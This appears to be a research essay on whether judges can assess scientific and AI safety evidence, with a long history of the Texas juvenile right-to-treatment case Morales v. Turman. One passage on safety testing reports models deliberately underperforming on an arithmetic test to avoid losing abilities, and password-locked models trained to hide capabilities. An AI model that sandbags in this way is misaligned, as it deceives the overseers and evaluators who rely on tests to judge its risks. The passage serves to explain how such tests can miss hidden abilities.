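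Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires judges to screen expert testimony for reliability. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and the expert has properly applied reliable methods. Most states have similar rules. California never adopted *Daubert*, but its supreme court gave trial judges a comparable gatekeeping role in 2012.

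Chief Justice William Rehnquist disagreed with part of the *Daubert* ruling. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on falsifiability, and he suspected that some trial judges wouldn't know either.

The four factors are hard to apply to AI safety. Much of the evidence about frontier models is in reports that developers publish without peer review. General acceptance is also hard to show because the field has no stable consensus, as Ziosi and colleagues found. That leaves falsifiability and error rates, the two factors judges find hardest.

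Judges and lawyers responded to the *Daubert* ruling. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes a 2001 study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who searched a database of court opinions. The chance that the reliability of an expert's evidence came into question rose from 68% to 71% in the four years before the ruling to between 76% and 89% in the four years after. Judges also found more experts unreliable. These figures show that judges became stricter, but not whether they were excluding the right experts.

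### What judges know about error

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of 400 state judges, chosen at random to represent judges across the country. In telephone interviews, the researchers asked them what each *Daubert* factor meant and how they would use it. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4% error rates. Yet 91% thought gatekeeping was an appropriate job for a judge, and 52% thought their education had prepared them for it, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

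The survey's response rate was 71%, which is high for busy judges, so the sample is probably representative. But the judges answered by telephone, with no briefs to read or experts to question, so the survey measured what they could explain unprepared rather than what they would decide after a week of argument. It is also about 25 years old.

Expert witnesses, as well as judges, can misunderstand error rates. *Up to the Courts* recounts how Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. Rakoff plainly knew what was wrong with this answer, but a judge who only wanted a number for the record might have accepted it.

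In a newer national survey, CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that judges on average underestimate how often most forensic methods go wrong, but much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners do. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence. The training may have caused this, or judges who were already sceptical may have sought more training.

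Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested reasoning about probability directly in 2001, with 167 federal magistrate judges. In one problem, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time, but the workers are careless with only 1 barrel in 1,000. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 careless ones and 999 careful ones will break loose, so the chance that this accident was due to carelessness is:

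90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

About 40% of the judges picked the correct range, 0 to 25%, and almost as many picked 76 to 100%. This is a poor result, but experts also struggle with such problems. In 1978, 18% of 60 doctors and students at Harvard hospitals correctly answered a similar question about a medical test, though they had no list of ranges to choose from.

### Whether a flawed study changes the ruling

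Judges might notice a flaw in a study even if they can't define that kind of flaw. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this with Florida judges. Each read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, and others read about one with a flaw: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the subjects. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

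Neither variation affected the judges' decisions. Overall, 17% would have admitted the testimony, and the rate was much the same for good and bad experiments. More than four in five would have excluded the psychologist's testimony even when her experiment was sound. On these figures, rejecting good evidence was a more common mistake than admitting bad evidence, though people often cite the result to show that judges let junk science into court.

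Scientific training helped judges a little. Trained judges rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but they were no better at noticing the missing control group or the possible bias.

Chorn and Kovera ran a newer experiment in 2019, which Palo Alto University summarises. They gave 111 judges a case that turned on a psychologist's intelligence test. In one version, the test was reliable and the psychologist didn't know what score to expect. In another she did know, and in a third the test was unreliable. These differences in quality again didn't affect whether judges admitted the evidence, but this time they admitted it at high rates. Judges in the two experiments seem to have reacted more to the kind of evidence than to its quality.

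O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, found that federal trial judges in 575 rulings favoured natural scientists, and medical and health experts, over social scientists. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases. Testing AI models is not an established discipline. Its specialists may be computer scientists, biologists or hackers without degrees, so a judge who uses an expert's discipline as a shortcut will learn little from it.

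Both of Kovera's experiments left out the opposing side. In a real case, a lawyer who wants to exclude an expert tells the judge what is wrong with the study. This should help judges spot flaws, but lawyers may miss them too. When Kovera and two colleagues gave attorneys the same materials as the Florida judges, 95% said they would try to exclude the psychologist, regardless of the quality of her experiment. But those attorneys had no expert to consult. In a case between OpenAI and the state of California, each side could afford several, so the judge would probably hear more about a study's flaws than these experiments suggest.

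### Judges who took a course in economics

In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Baye and Wright checked whether either party had appealed each of 714 American antitrust rulings from 1996 to 2006. They classed a ruling as complex if it contained any of 14 terms, such as "econometrics" or "regression". They classed a judge as trained if the judge had attended a two-and-a-half-week course in basic economics at George Mason University before the ruling.

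| Rulings | Number | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 492 | 26.2% |
| Complex cases | 222 | 50.5% |
| Untrained judges | 617 | 35.5% |
| Trained judges | 97 | 22.7% |

With controls for the type of case, the plaintiff and the court, complexity still raised the chance of an appeal by about 11 percentage points. Training lowered that chance by about 11 points in simple cases but had no statistically significant effect in complex ones.

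More than half of the raw difference in appeal rates between trained and untrained judges comes from 73 rulings by the Federal Trade Commission's own administrative judges, none of whom took the course. Parties appealed 92% of those rulings, and the appeals went to the commission itself. Without those rulings, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%, and the difference shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5. Baye and Wright control for this in their fullest model, but the effect of training is then significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually accept.

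An appeal is also an imperfect sign of a mistake, because parties appeal when the stakes are high, and the complex cases probably involved more money. Reversals would be better evidence, but appeals courts reversed only about three rulings by trained judges in the sample. Judges chose whether to attend the course, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

A short course in machine learning might help a judge see through a bad argument about what a parameter is. But if the antitrust result for complex cases also holds for AI, the course won't help much when two well-paid experts disagree about how to interpret a test of a model's hacking skills.

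### Juries, legislators and officials

Nobody seems to have given the same test to judges, jurors, legislators and regulators, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies. The best evidence is on jurors. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case that included a study with the same kinds of flaw that the Florida judges had seen. The participants rated the study lower when it had no control group but missed the confound and the experimenter bias.

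In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose any unreliable evidence the judge admitted. In an Association for Psychological Science article, Kovera reviews her attempts to test this assumption. Cross-examination helped mock jurors notice a missing control group but not an unreliable test. Opposing experts mostly made jurors doubt both sides, unless the expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaw. Jurors therefore don't seem to be a good substitute for judges on technical questions, though judges may be only slightly better.

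Legislators don't obviously do better. In a survey of British members of parliament published by the Royal Statistical Society in 2022, only about half knew that the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses is 25%. Officials make mistakes too. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found that staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry read the same table of figures less accurately when told it was about the minimum wage than when told it was about a skin cream, presumably because they had opinions about the minimum wage.

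None of this shows that judges understand frontier models as well as specialists at CAISI. An agency's specialists work on one subject for years, whereas courts assign most cases to judges at random. But experts can still be biased, and judges at least have no AI policy of their own to defend.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

Two federal judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, argued about these limits long before anyone measured them. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued. A panel of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington studied the evidence, found "clear errors of judgment" by the EPA and struck the rule down. The full court of nine reheard the case and upheld the rule in March 1976. OpenJurist's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* lists Bazelon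 and Leventhal among the five judges in the majority, but they disagreed about how a court should reach that outcome.

Bazelon thought that judges should stay out of the science. In his opinion, which Justia reproduces, he called the review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He expected judges with opposing views to find plausible but simplistic reasons for whichever side they preferred. Courts should instead make sure that the agency followed a thorough and open procedure, he argued, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. (Bazelon was no enemy of judicial power, and ten years earlier he had written the first major ruling on a confined patient's right to treatment.)

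Leventhal replied that judges are expected by law to learn whatever technical background a case requires, as they already did in patent cases. He said they should be restrained in second-guessing an agency, but a judge who refused to look at the science couldn't tell a reasoned decision from an arbitrary one. If the technical difficulties grew too large, he wrote, Congress could create specialist courts.

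The court's own opinion is some evidence for Leventhal. One study had measured lead in the blood of women living at different distances from a main road. Those 3.7 metres away averaged 23.1 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, while those 38 metres away averaged 17.4. The industry pointed to a second neighbourhood, where distance made no difference. The judges noticed that the closest group there lived 33.5 metres from the road, and that most of the lead in the air was gone by 30 metres, so there was no reason to expect a difference.

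The companies also objected to an experiment in which volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks. The prisoners' blood lead almost doubled, to 37, but stayed under the warning level of 40. The majority answered that the companies were faulting the study because it "did not continue until the subjects were poisoned".

Later evidence supported the majority, as Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, in step with the lead in petrol. But the three-judge panel had studied the same record just as earnestly and reached the opposite conclusion, which is what Bazelon had warned about. The judges also disagreed about the law, since the majority thought the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof of harm. They would have had less reason to argue about the evidence from blood samples if the statute had been clearer.

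### How far courts defer on science

The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's solution two years later. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), environmental groups challenged a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the effects of nuclear waste. The commission had relied heavily on a short statement from one official, whom opponents couldn't cross-examine. Bazelon sent the rule back because he found the procedure inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and held that courts may not impose procedures that neither Congress nor the agency has required.

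According to the D.C. Bar, Leventhal was the principal author of the requirements that an agency disclose the data behind a rule and respond to all significant comments. Those parts of the procedure survived, and an AI commission would have to follow both.

The waste rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The NRC had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, and Bazelon's court had struck the rule down again. The Supreme Court upheld it because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and was making predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court wrote that on such questions a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

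The NRC's assumption depended on a permanent burial site, and the United States still has none for its commercial reactor waste. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington rejected a later NRC finding partly because the agency hadn't considered what would happen if nobody ever built one. The judges didn't need to know nuclear physics to notice this omission.

*Baltimore Gas* is still good law. Less than three weeks after that ruling, though, the Supreme Court threw out the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, because officials had barely explained the decision. In 2024, *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean, but not on scientific findings. In 2025, the Court again told judges to defer to agencies on the technical content of environmental reviews.

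If a commission set a risk threshold for AI, a court would mostly check that the commission had considered the right things and explained its reasoning, which judges can do fairly well. The lawsuits against OpenAI are harder for judges because no agency has made a finding that a court could defer to.

In *Ohio v. EPA*, a smog case decided the day before *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion for the Supreme Court confused nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Neither the justices nor their clerks caught the error before publication, according to *Post-Chevron era tests courts' readiness to tackle science* (Reilly and King, 2024). The Court soon corrected it. The New Republic's *Why the Supreme Court Shouldn't Try to Do the EPA's Job* uses the error to attack the Court but grants that it would be trivial in almost any other document.

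The error in naming a gas didn't affect the result. The justices voted 5–4 to put the EPA's plan on hold, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*. They disagreed over whether the agency had explained what would happen to its emission limits if some states dropped out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the limits didn't depend on which states took part. That dispute was about the EPA's method, which a majority could have misjudged even if it had named every gas correctly.

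### Borrowed expertise

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets judges appoint their own experts. The best-known example comes from the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which thousands of women said that their implants had caused diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling the federal cases, appointed a panel made up of an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. The panel reported in late 1998 that the evidence didn't support a link. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reached the same conclusion in 1999.

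The panel seems to have got the science right, but it came late. The manufacturers had agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion in 1994, and one of them, Dow Corning, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. One of the four panellists also turned out to have had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving, but Pointer kept him on. A court would have more trouble finding neutral experts on frontier models, since so many have worked for a developer or received money from one. Over the two years the panel took, developers would replace the model in dispute several times.

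Few judges appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so, and Baye and Wright found no court-appointed experts in the 714 antitrust rulings they studied. American judges are used to letting the parties choose the witnesses, and they worry that a jury will simply believe the court's expert.

A special master can take on more of the work by holding hearings and recommending findings to the judge. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in 1997. An appeals court removed him the next year because the judge had handed over questions that he should have decided himself. Technical help was less controversial once the case was over. The final judgment set up a committee of three software experts, with access to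 Microsoft's source code, to check whether the company was complying. A court that ordered OpenAI to run secure tests could set up a similar committee.

Specialist courts are the most ambitious option. Sweden's environmental courts include technically trained judges, who vote alongside the lawyers. The United States has sent patent appeals to one court, the Federal Circuit, since 1982. The evidence that specialisation improves decisions is thin. Baye and Wright found that judges who had written more antitrust opinions were not appealed significantly less often, though most judges in the sample had written few or none. David Schwartz found in 2008 that trial judges didn't get better at interpreting patents with practice, as measured by reversals. An AI court would also have very little work, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

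### A manual for judges

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is the cheapest of the aids. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, publishes it with the National Academies and gives it to judges. The fourth edition, published in 2025, is the first to include a guide to AI, written by a former judge and a law professor. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) is meant to help judges know which questions to ask, not to make them technologists. Those questions include whether a developer designed a model for the use in dispute and whether the person deciding the case understands the model's limits.

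So far, judges have mostly needed to understand AI as a source of evidence. *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us* (Dellefave, 2026) highlights deepfakes, biased algorithms and access to training data. A court setting a standard of care for developers needs to know other things, especially how far it can trust a safety test.

Baker and Hobart warn that the field would change before their guide was printed. The guide also contains an error. They write that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned without training data. That version was first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, and a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them. The error is unlikely to matter in a lawsuit, but if a reviewed reference work can contain such a mistake, a judge working alone could make one too.

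Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* describes a correction in the manual's new edition, whose statistics guide criticises the previous edition's epidemiology guide for a misleading account of confidence intervals that courts had often quoted.

Neutrality is a harder problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly advocacy group, complained that scientists with ties to plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted parts of the new edition. It objected most to the guide on climate science, a subject on which cities and states are suing oil companies. The law firm Dechert lists that guide among the edition's additions, but the Federal Judicial Center leaves it out of its description. A future guide to testing frontier models would face the same suspicion from one side or the other.

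### Could the test have missed something?

Suppose a developer releases a model, someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The developer says that before release it asked the model to carry out a similar attack 100 times and the model failed every time. The judge has to decide whether the developer acted reasonably in relying on that result.

If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a test of n attempts finds nothing is:

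(1 − p)^n

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 test attempts all fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Less than 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 63% |

The test rules out the top row but provides little evidence about the bottom one, where a patient attacker would probably still get in. An honest expert could tell the court that the model failed in all 100 attempts, and the court could easily conclude that the model was harmless. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to understand error rates, especially how often a test misses something that is there.

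The formula also assumes that the testers tried as hard as the attacker. They may have given the model less time or worse tools, or stopped when it refused. A model may even do badly on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with documents indicating that the developers would remove some of a model's abilities if it scored high. Some of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately got answers wrong. More attempts under the same conditions wouldn't reveal a capability the model was hiding.

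A judge can't work out how likely it is that a developer's tests missed an ability, but can ask whether the developer checked. A developer can check by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether testers find it. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. A developer that has never tried a check like this doesn't know how often its tests miss abilities, and a lawyer can show that in a few minutes of cross-examination.

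*The State of Science in the Courtroom* (Petroff, 2025), by a scientist who worked at the Federal Judicial Center, describes how often judges have to make definite decisions on uncertain science. In a case about AI safety tests, a judge can do this by finding a developer careless for not measuring its tests' error rate. If the developer did measure it and found that its tests miss a dangerous skill one time in ten, the court must decide whether that is good enough. Neither *Daubert* nor the manual sets an acceptable rate, and the experts on both sides can only offer their opinions.

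## What courts ordered for juvenile institutions

In the 1970s, American federal judges set exact standards in another field where the experts were unsure. They told state institutions for delinquent children how many pupils a special-needs teacher could have, which intelligence tests psychologists should use and how many postage stamps a child should get each week. They did this because the states had promised these children treatment and often hadn't provided any.

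### The bargain behind juvenile courts

Chicago opened the first juvenile court in 1899, and most states soon copied it. Its founders wanted to help children in trouble instead of punishing them. Under a doctrine called *parens patriae*, the state was supposed to act as a parent, and a parent can correct a child without a jury or a fixed sentence. Judges could therefore send children to institutions with little formality, often until they grew up. They could also do this for "status offences" such as truancy and running away, which are not crimes when adults do them.

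In 1964 an Arizona judge committed Gerald Gault, who was 15, for up to six years over an obscene phone call. An adult would have faced at most a $50 fine or two months in jail. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled in his case that children facing confinement must have notice of the charges, a lawyer and a chance to question witnesses. The Court had warned the year before that a child might get "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's legal protections nor the care that was supposed to replace them.

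The Gault ruling addressed the missing protections, and lawyers who wanted courts to address the missing care as well borrowed an argument used in cases about mental hospitals.

### From a proposal to a staffing ratio

Morton Birnbaum, a doctor and lawyer, proposed a "right to treatment" in 1960. He argued that if a state locked up mentally ill people to treat them, courts should release anyone whose treatment was inadequate. According to the Pennsylvania Child Advocate's *Systemic and Personalized Accountability to Indigent and Disenfranchised Children*, a critical history of the idea from about 1979, Birnbaum expected a flood of lawsuits and hoped the threat of release would then push legislatures to set standards and pay for them.

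The first big case, *Rouse v. Cameron* (1966), came from Washington. Charles Rouse had been found with a dangerous weapon, an offence that carried at most a year in jail. A court acquitted him because of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital, where he was still confined more than three years later. Judge David Bazelon ruled that a recent statute gave such patients a right to treatment. The hospital didn't have to cure Rouse, but it had to make a genuine effort and provide treatment that was adequate by the knowledge of the time. Bazelon suggested that the Constitution might require this too, which mattered because a legislature can repeal a right that exists only in a statute.

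Judge Frank Johnson of Alabama took that step in *Wyatt v. Stickney*. Bryce Hospital, which held about 5,000 patients, had dismissed 99 employees in 1970 to save money. Johnson held in 1971 that committed patients had a constitutional right to treatment that gave them a realistic chance to improve. He gave the state time to produce its own standards, found its efforts inadequate, and issued detailed orders in April 1972. For every 250 patients, a hospital needed at least:

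- 2 psychiatrists
- 4 other doctors
- 12 registered nurses
- 1 psychologist with a doctorate
- 2 social workers with master's degrees

He also required one toilet for every eight patients, no more than six beds in a room, and a temperature between 68 and 83 degrees Fahrenheit. For 5,000 patients, the staffing ratios required 40 psychiatrists and 240 registered nurses. Bryce had 21 registered nurses after the dismissals.

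The two sides had already agreed on most of Johnson's figures, and the state's mental health officials may not have minded an order they could show the legislature when asking for money.

### The first juvenile cases

Judges applied the same reasoning to children within months. The Pennsylvania Child Advocate identifies the Rhode Island case *Inmates of Boys' Training School v. Affleck* (1972) as the first to recognise a constitutional right to treatment for confined juveniles. Staff at the school had put boys in dark, cold cells with little more than a mattress and a toilet. Judge Raymond Pettine ordered the school to give isolated boys soap, toilet paper, daily showers, clean underwear and enough light to read by, all of which can be justified without a psychologist's expertise.

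*Martarella v. Kelley* (1972) concerned New York City children who had committed no crime but whom a court considered in need of supervision. The city held them in locked detention centres, and Judge Morris Lasker ruled that it could do so only if it gave them adequate treatment.

In *Nelson v. Heyne* (1974), a federal appeals court condemned two practices at the Indiana Boys School, where staff beat boys with a wooden paddle and injected them with tranquillisers. *Alicia Morales, et al. v. James Turman, et al*, Susan Finley's 1977 doctoral dissertation on the Texas litigation, describes how the injections worked. Doctors left standing orders with doses based on a boy's weight, and nurses or guards decided when to inject him. No medically competent person examined him before or after. The appeals court also held that the boys had a right to treatment that met minimum standards and suited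 each of them individually, but it left the trial judge to set the minimum.

### How the Texas case began

In January 1971 two lawyers visited a state school for girls in Gainesville, Texas, to interview six of the girls. All six said a juvenile court had sent them there without a hearing. When the lawyers came back, the Texas Youth Council, which ran the school, insisted that a supervisor sit in on the interviews. The lawyers sued for the right to talk to their clients in private.

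The suit grew into the most ambitious of the juvenile cases. In *Morales v. Turman*, Judge William Wayne Justice (1974) reports that the court sent a questionnaire to the children in the Council's schools. Of the 2,294 who replied, 1,143 had not had a lawyer, and 280 of those had not had a hearing either. In December 1972, the state agreed to an order on lawyers and hearings. A six-week trial on conditions inside the schools followed in the summer of 1973.

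By then, five of the Council's six schools held 1,965 children. Of those admitted in fiscal year 1972, 9% of the boys and 4% of the girls were sent there for violent crimes, while 68% of the girls were sent for "disobedience and immoral conduct".

The worst school was Mountain View, a maximum-security institution for boys. Guards made boys stand against a wall with their hands in their pockets and punched them in the stomach, a practice they called "racking". They sprayed tear gas at boys who refused to work. One boy spent 15 days in the security wing for gambling for candy, and another spent 23 days there for not doing exercises. Boys in the wing swung heavy picks at the ground for five hours a day, though nobody planted anything there. A prison expert who had just visited Angola, Louisiana's notorious adult prison, found Mountain View more tense and more regimented.

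The judge had unusually good evidence. He heard from children, staff and former staff, and he had appointed four trained observers who went into the schools, joined in daily activities and talked to everyone. On 31 August 1973 he issued an emergency order that banned the beatings, the pointless labour, and tear gas except in real emergencies. These practices were cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment, so he could have banned them without any theory of treatment.

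### What the judge required

The full opinion came a year later and went much further. Justice relied on a recent ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, in favour of a mental patient named Kenneth Donaldson. That ruling supported a right to treatment because a state acts arbitrarily if it confines people for treatment but doesn't treat them, and because it owes people something in return when it confines them without the usual protections of a criminal trial. Texas law also described the Youth Council's purpose as rehabilitation, and the state conceded that this law gave the children a right to treatment.

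The opinion then compared what the schools provided with what the experts said was the minimum:

| Subject | What the judge found | What he required |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Two psychologists at a centre that received about 1,700 boys a year | About 15 hours of testing for each child; one psychologist for every three boys assessed per week |
| Special education | No certified special-education teacher at Gatesville, where 102 boys had recorded IQs below 70 | One certified teacher for every eight children who needed one |
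| Caseworkers | 40 to 55 boys each at Gatesville, often with no training in social work | Enough for "personalized care", with relevant degrees and qualified supervisors |
| Psychiatry | Four psychiatrist-days a week for more than 1,000 boys at Gatesville | Enough certified child psychiatrists to treat every child who needed it |
| Isolation | Up to 30 days in Mountain View's security wing, usually on a guard's decision | A hearing after 5 days in solitary confinement, or 10 days in a locked security building |
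| Maximum security | No written criteria for sending boys there | Only "exceptionally dangerous" children, as decided by a panel of psychiatrists and psychologists |

The centre received about 33 boys a week, so it needed 11 psychologists to meet the first row's ratio of three boys per psychologist. It had two, and one of them spent more than half his time on other work.

Some of the requirements resembled textbook advice more than constitutional rules. Psychologists had to use the Wechsler intelligence test instead of the Lorge-Thorndike. Boys and girls had to live in a coeducational setting, except in very small institutions. Children had a right to choose their own hairstyles and to have their meals supervised by a licensed dietician. Some of these may have been excellent ideas, but a test named in a court order can go out of date, just as a number in a statute can. The publisher of the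 Wechsler test for children replaced it with a revised version that same year.

The judge declined to spell out the rights concerning daily life because he recognized that a rule suited to a group home for six children might be wrong for an institution with thirty.

His most drastic conclusion was that Texas had to close Gatesville and Mountain View, because he found the brutality there too ingrained for any reform to remove. The state also had to end its practice of sending nearly every child to an institution and create alternatives closer to home, such as group homes and day programmes. The few children who still needed close confinement were to have almost one staff member each.

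### Where the standards came from

Almost every standard in the opinion begins by citing expert witnesses. Both sides called them, and so did several outside groups that took part as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. These groups included the federal Justice Department and, according to Finley, the American Psychological Association, the American Orthopsychiatric Association and the Child Welfare League. Their representatives toured five of the six schools and presented six witnesses. The judge also drew on published standards, especially those of a national advisory commission that wanted states to close their juvenile institutions.

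He stressed how often the experts agreed, including those who testified for Texas. They agreed that children need privacy, that staff need training and that families should take part in treatment. Their agreement is good evidence that the schools were failing, but they agreed much less on numbers. Witnesses' recommendations ranged from 6 to 12 children for each houseparent (an adult who supervised a girls' cottage) or guard. Most wanted no more than 20 children per caseworker, but one would have accepted 30. Estimates of the share of children who needed a secure institution ran from 10% to 50%.

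Jerome Miller, who had recently closed most of the juvenile institutions in Massachusetts, warned that nobody could set a staffing ratio without knowing what the staff were supposed to do. He said that even one caseworker for every five boys would accomplish little at Mountain View.

The witnesses disagreed about how many houseparents and caseworkers were needed, and for those jobs the judge ordered "adequate" numbers without giving a figure. He then told the parties to draft a plan within limits he set. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and the other outside groups could each send one lawyer and one expert, and Texas could send two lawyers and three experts. If the experts couldn't agree on a standard, he would choose between their versions.

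Other judges supervised similar lists. The Youth Law Center's *Conditions of Juvenile Confinement* (1980) collects court decrees under 19 headings, from diet to staff, and isolation takes up the most pages. The rules on mail varied widely. Texas had to give each child at least three stamps a week. For children who couldn't afford stamps, a Massachusetts centre had to pay for up to seven letters a week and an Indiana jail for up to three. The last two figures came from settlements, as did many of the numbers in these court orders. A settlement can promise more than the Constitution requires, so nobody had to prove that the Constitution required seven letters.

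### The appeals

Texas appealed before the plan was complete. In July 1976 the Fifth Circuit threw out the ruling because it thought three judges should have heard the case instead of one. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 1977 and sent the case back.

By then the right to treatment had lost much of its support. The Supreme Court had decided Donaldson's case on narrower grounds in 1975. The justices held that a state could not simply confine a harmless person who could live safely outside, but they did not decide whether he had a right to treatment. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote separately to reject the idea that a state owes people treatment in return for confining them under weaker procedures.

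In November 1977 the Fifth Circuit ordered a new hearing on what had changed in Texas since the trial. It also called the judge's minimum requirements "excessively detailed", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Turman*. The Pennsylvania Child Advocate adds that the court doubted whether juveniles had a right to treatment, and suggested that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment could deal with the abuses.

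The parties negotiated a settlement and submitted it in June 1983. Judge Justice refused to approve it until they fixed several defects, including too little money for the outside committee that would inspect the schools. Texas would also know about each visit in advance, so staff could rehearse for it. The settlement became final in 1984, 13 years after the two lawyers had asked to see their clients alone, and by then all the original children had been adults for years.

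### What changed in Texas

The detailed standards of 1974 never became a final order, but Texas still changed a good deal. Finley interviewed the Youth Council's senior officials in February 1977 and compared its budgets. Spending on community services had risen from about $0.9 million in fiscal year 1974 to a budgeted $9.2 million in 1977. The money paid for halfway houses, places in private homes for children, and grants to counties that sent fewer children to the state. A county received $4,050 for each commitment below its usual number, though only about a fifth of counties had joined the grant program by early 1977.

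At the time of the trial, five of the schools alone held 1,965 children. By June 1976 the number in all the institutions had fallen to 1,232, more than a third lower. The Council's director, Ron Jackson, thought the revelations had horrified juvenile court judges, who then refused to send children there. That is plausible, but a new Texas family code had also taken effect in September 1973. Under it, courts could no longer send children to the Council for truancy or running away, which accounted for 80% of the girls at one school, so some of the fall would have happened without a lawsuit. By November 1976 the number had risen to 1,374.

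The schools complied best with the simple parts of the order. They stopped reading children's mail, had a registered nurse available around the clock and screened new staff psychologically. Officials said beatings were no longer tolerated as a matter of policy. Solitary confinement was still the main punishment, but staff had to visit isolated children and file written reports to justify longer stays. Mountain View became a prison for women.

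Orders that needed money or specialists were carried out much less fully. The legislature hadn't paid for the extra psychologists, and the schools were still using the tests that the judge had rejected. Each caseworker had 36 to 38 children, nearly twice what most of the experts had recommended. Jackson admitted that the educational programmes had mostly weakened since the ruling. Nothing had come of the order for bilingual teaching because, he said, "bilingual" was impossible to define. Gatesville received nearly half of the money for improving buildings in 1976, and the state didn't close it as a juvenile institution until 1979.

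Most of this comes from the officials whose performance was in question, so their account of the beatings deserves some caution. The budgets are firmer evidence. Nobody had figures on whether the children committed fewer crimes after release, which was the purpose of treating them. Jackson credited himself and a consulting firm with the new programmes but admitted using the ruling as a "hammer" when he wanted money from the legislature, which is close to what Birnbaum had hoped for.

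The improvement didn't last. In 2007 Texans learned that administrators at another of the state's juvenile institutions had sexually abused boys and that officials had failed to act on warnings. In 2024 the Justice Department reported excessive force, long periods of isolation and sexual abuse at five state juvenile institutions.

### Courts that refused

Some judges thought from the start that courts should not set treatment standards. In *Burnham v. Department of Public Health* (1972), patients in Georgia's mental hospitals asked a federal judge for much the same relief that Johnson had ordered in Alabama. Judge Sidney Smith dismissed the case three months after Johnson's order. He found no constitutional right to treatment and no manageable standard for judging whether treatment was adequate. Psychiatrists disagreed about what worked, and he didn't see how a judge could settle the matter.

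Alabama's ratios are only a partial answer to Smith. They show that a court can write an enforceable standard, since compliance can be checked by counting nurses. But both sides had agreed to most of the ratios Johnson ordered, and a hospital could employ the required 12 nurses per 250 patients and still treat people badly. The Fifth Circuit reversed Smith's ruling in 1974 and supported the right to treatment.

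The Pennsylvania Child Advocate, a group that represented children, also described weaknesses in the two arguments for the right to treatment. If the state owes treatment in exchange for taking away a child's legal protections, that duty ends once the child has a lawyer and a proper hearing, as children increasingly did after the Gault ruling. If the state owes treatment because treatment is its stated purpose, it can change the purpose, and a growing number of states were already rewriting their juvenile laws to emphasise deterrence and public safety. The group concluded that advocates should give up on the right to treatment.

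The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a constitutional right to rehabilitation in *Santana v. Collazo* (1983), a case about two juvenile institutions in Puerto Rico. The court accepted that rehabilitation was good policy, but reasoned that a state may also confine young offenders to protect other people, even if it doesn't treat them. It also held that the Constitution did not require a state to offer treatment in return for a less formal trial.

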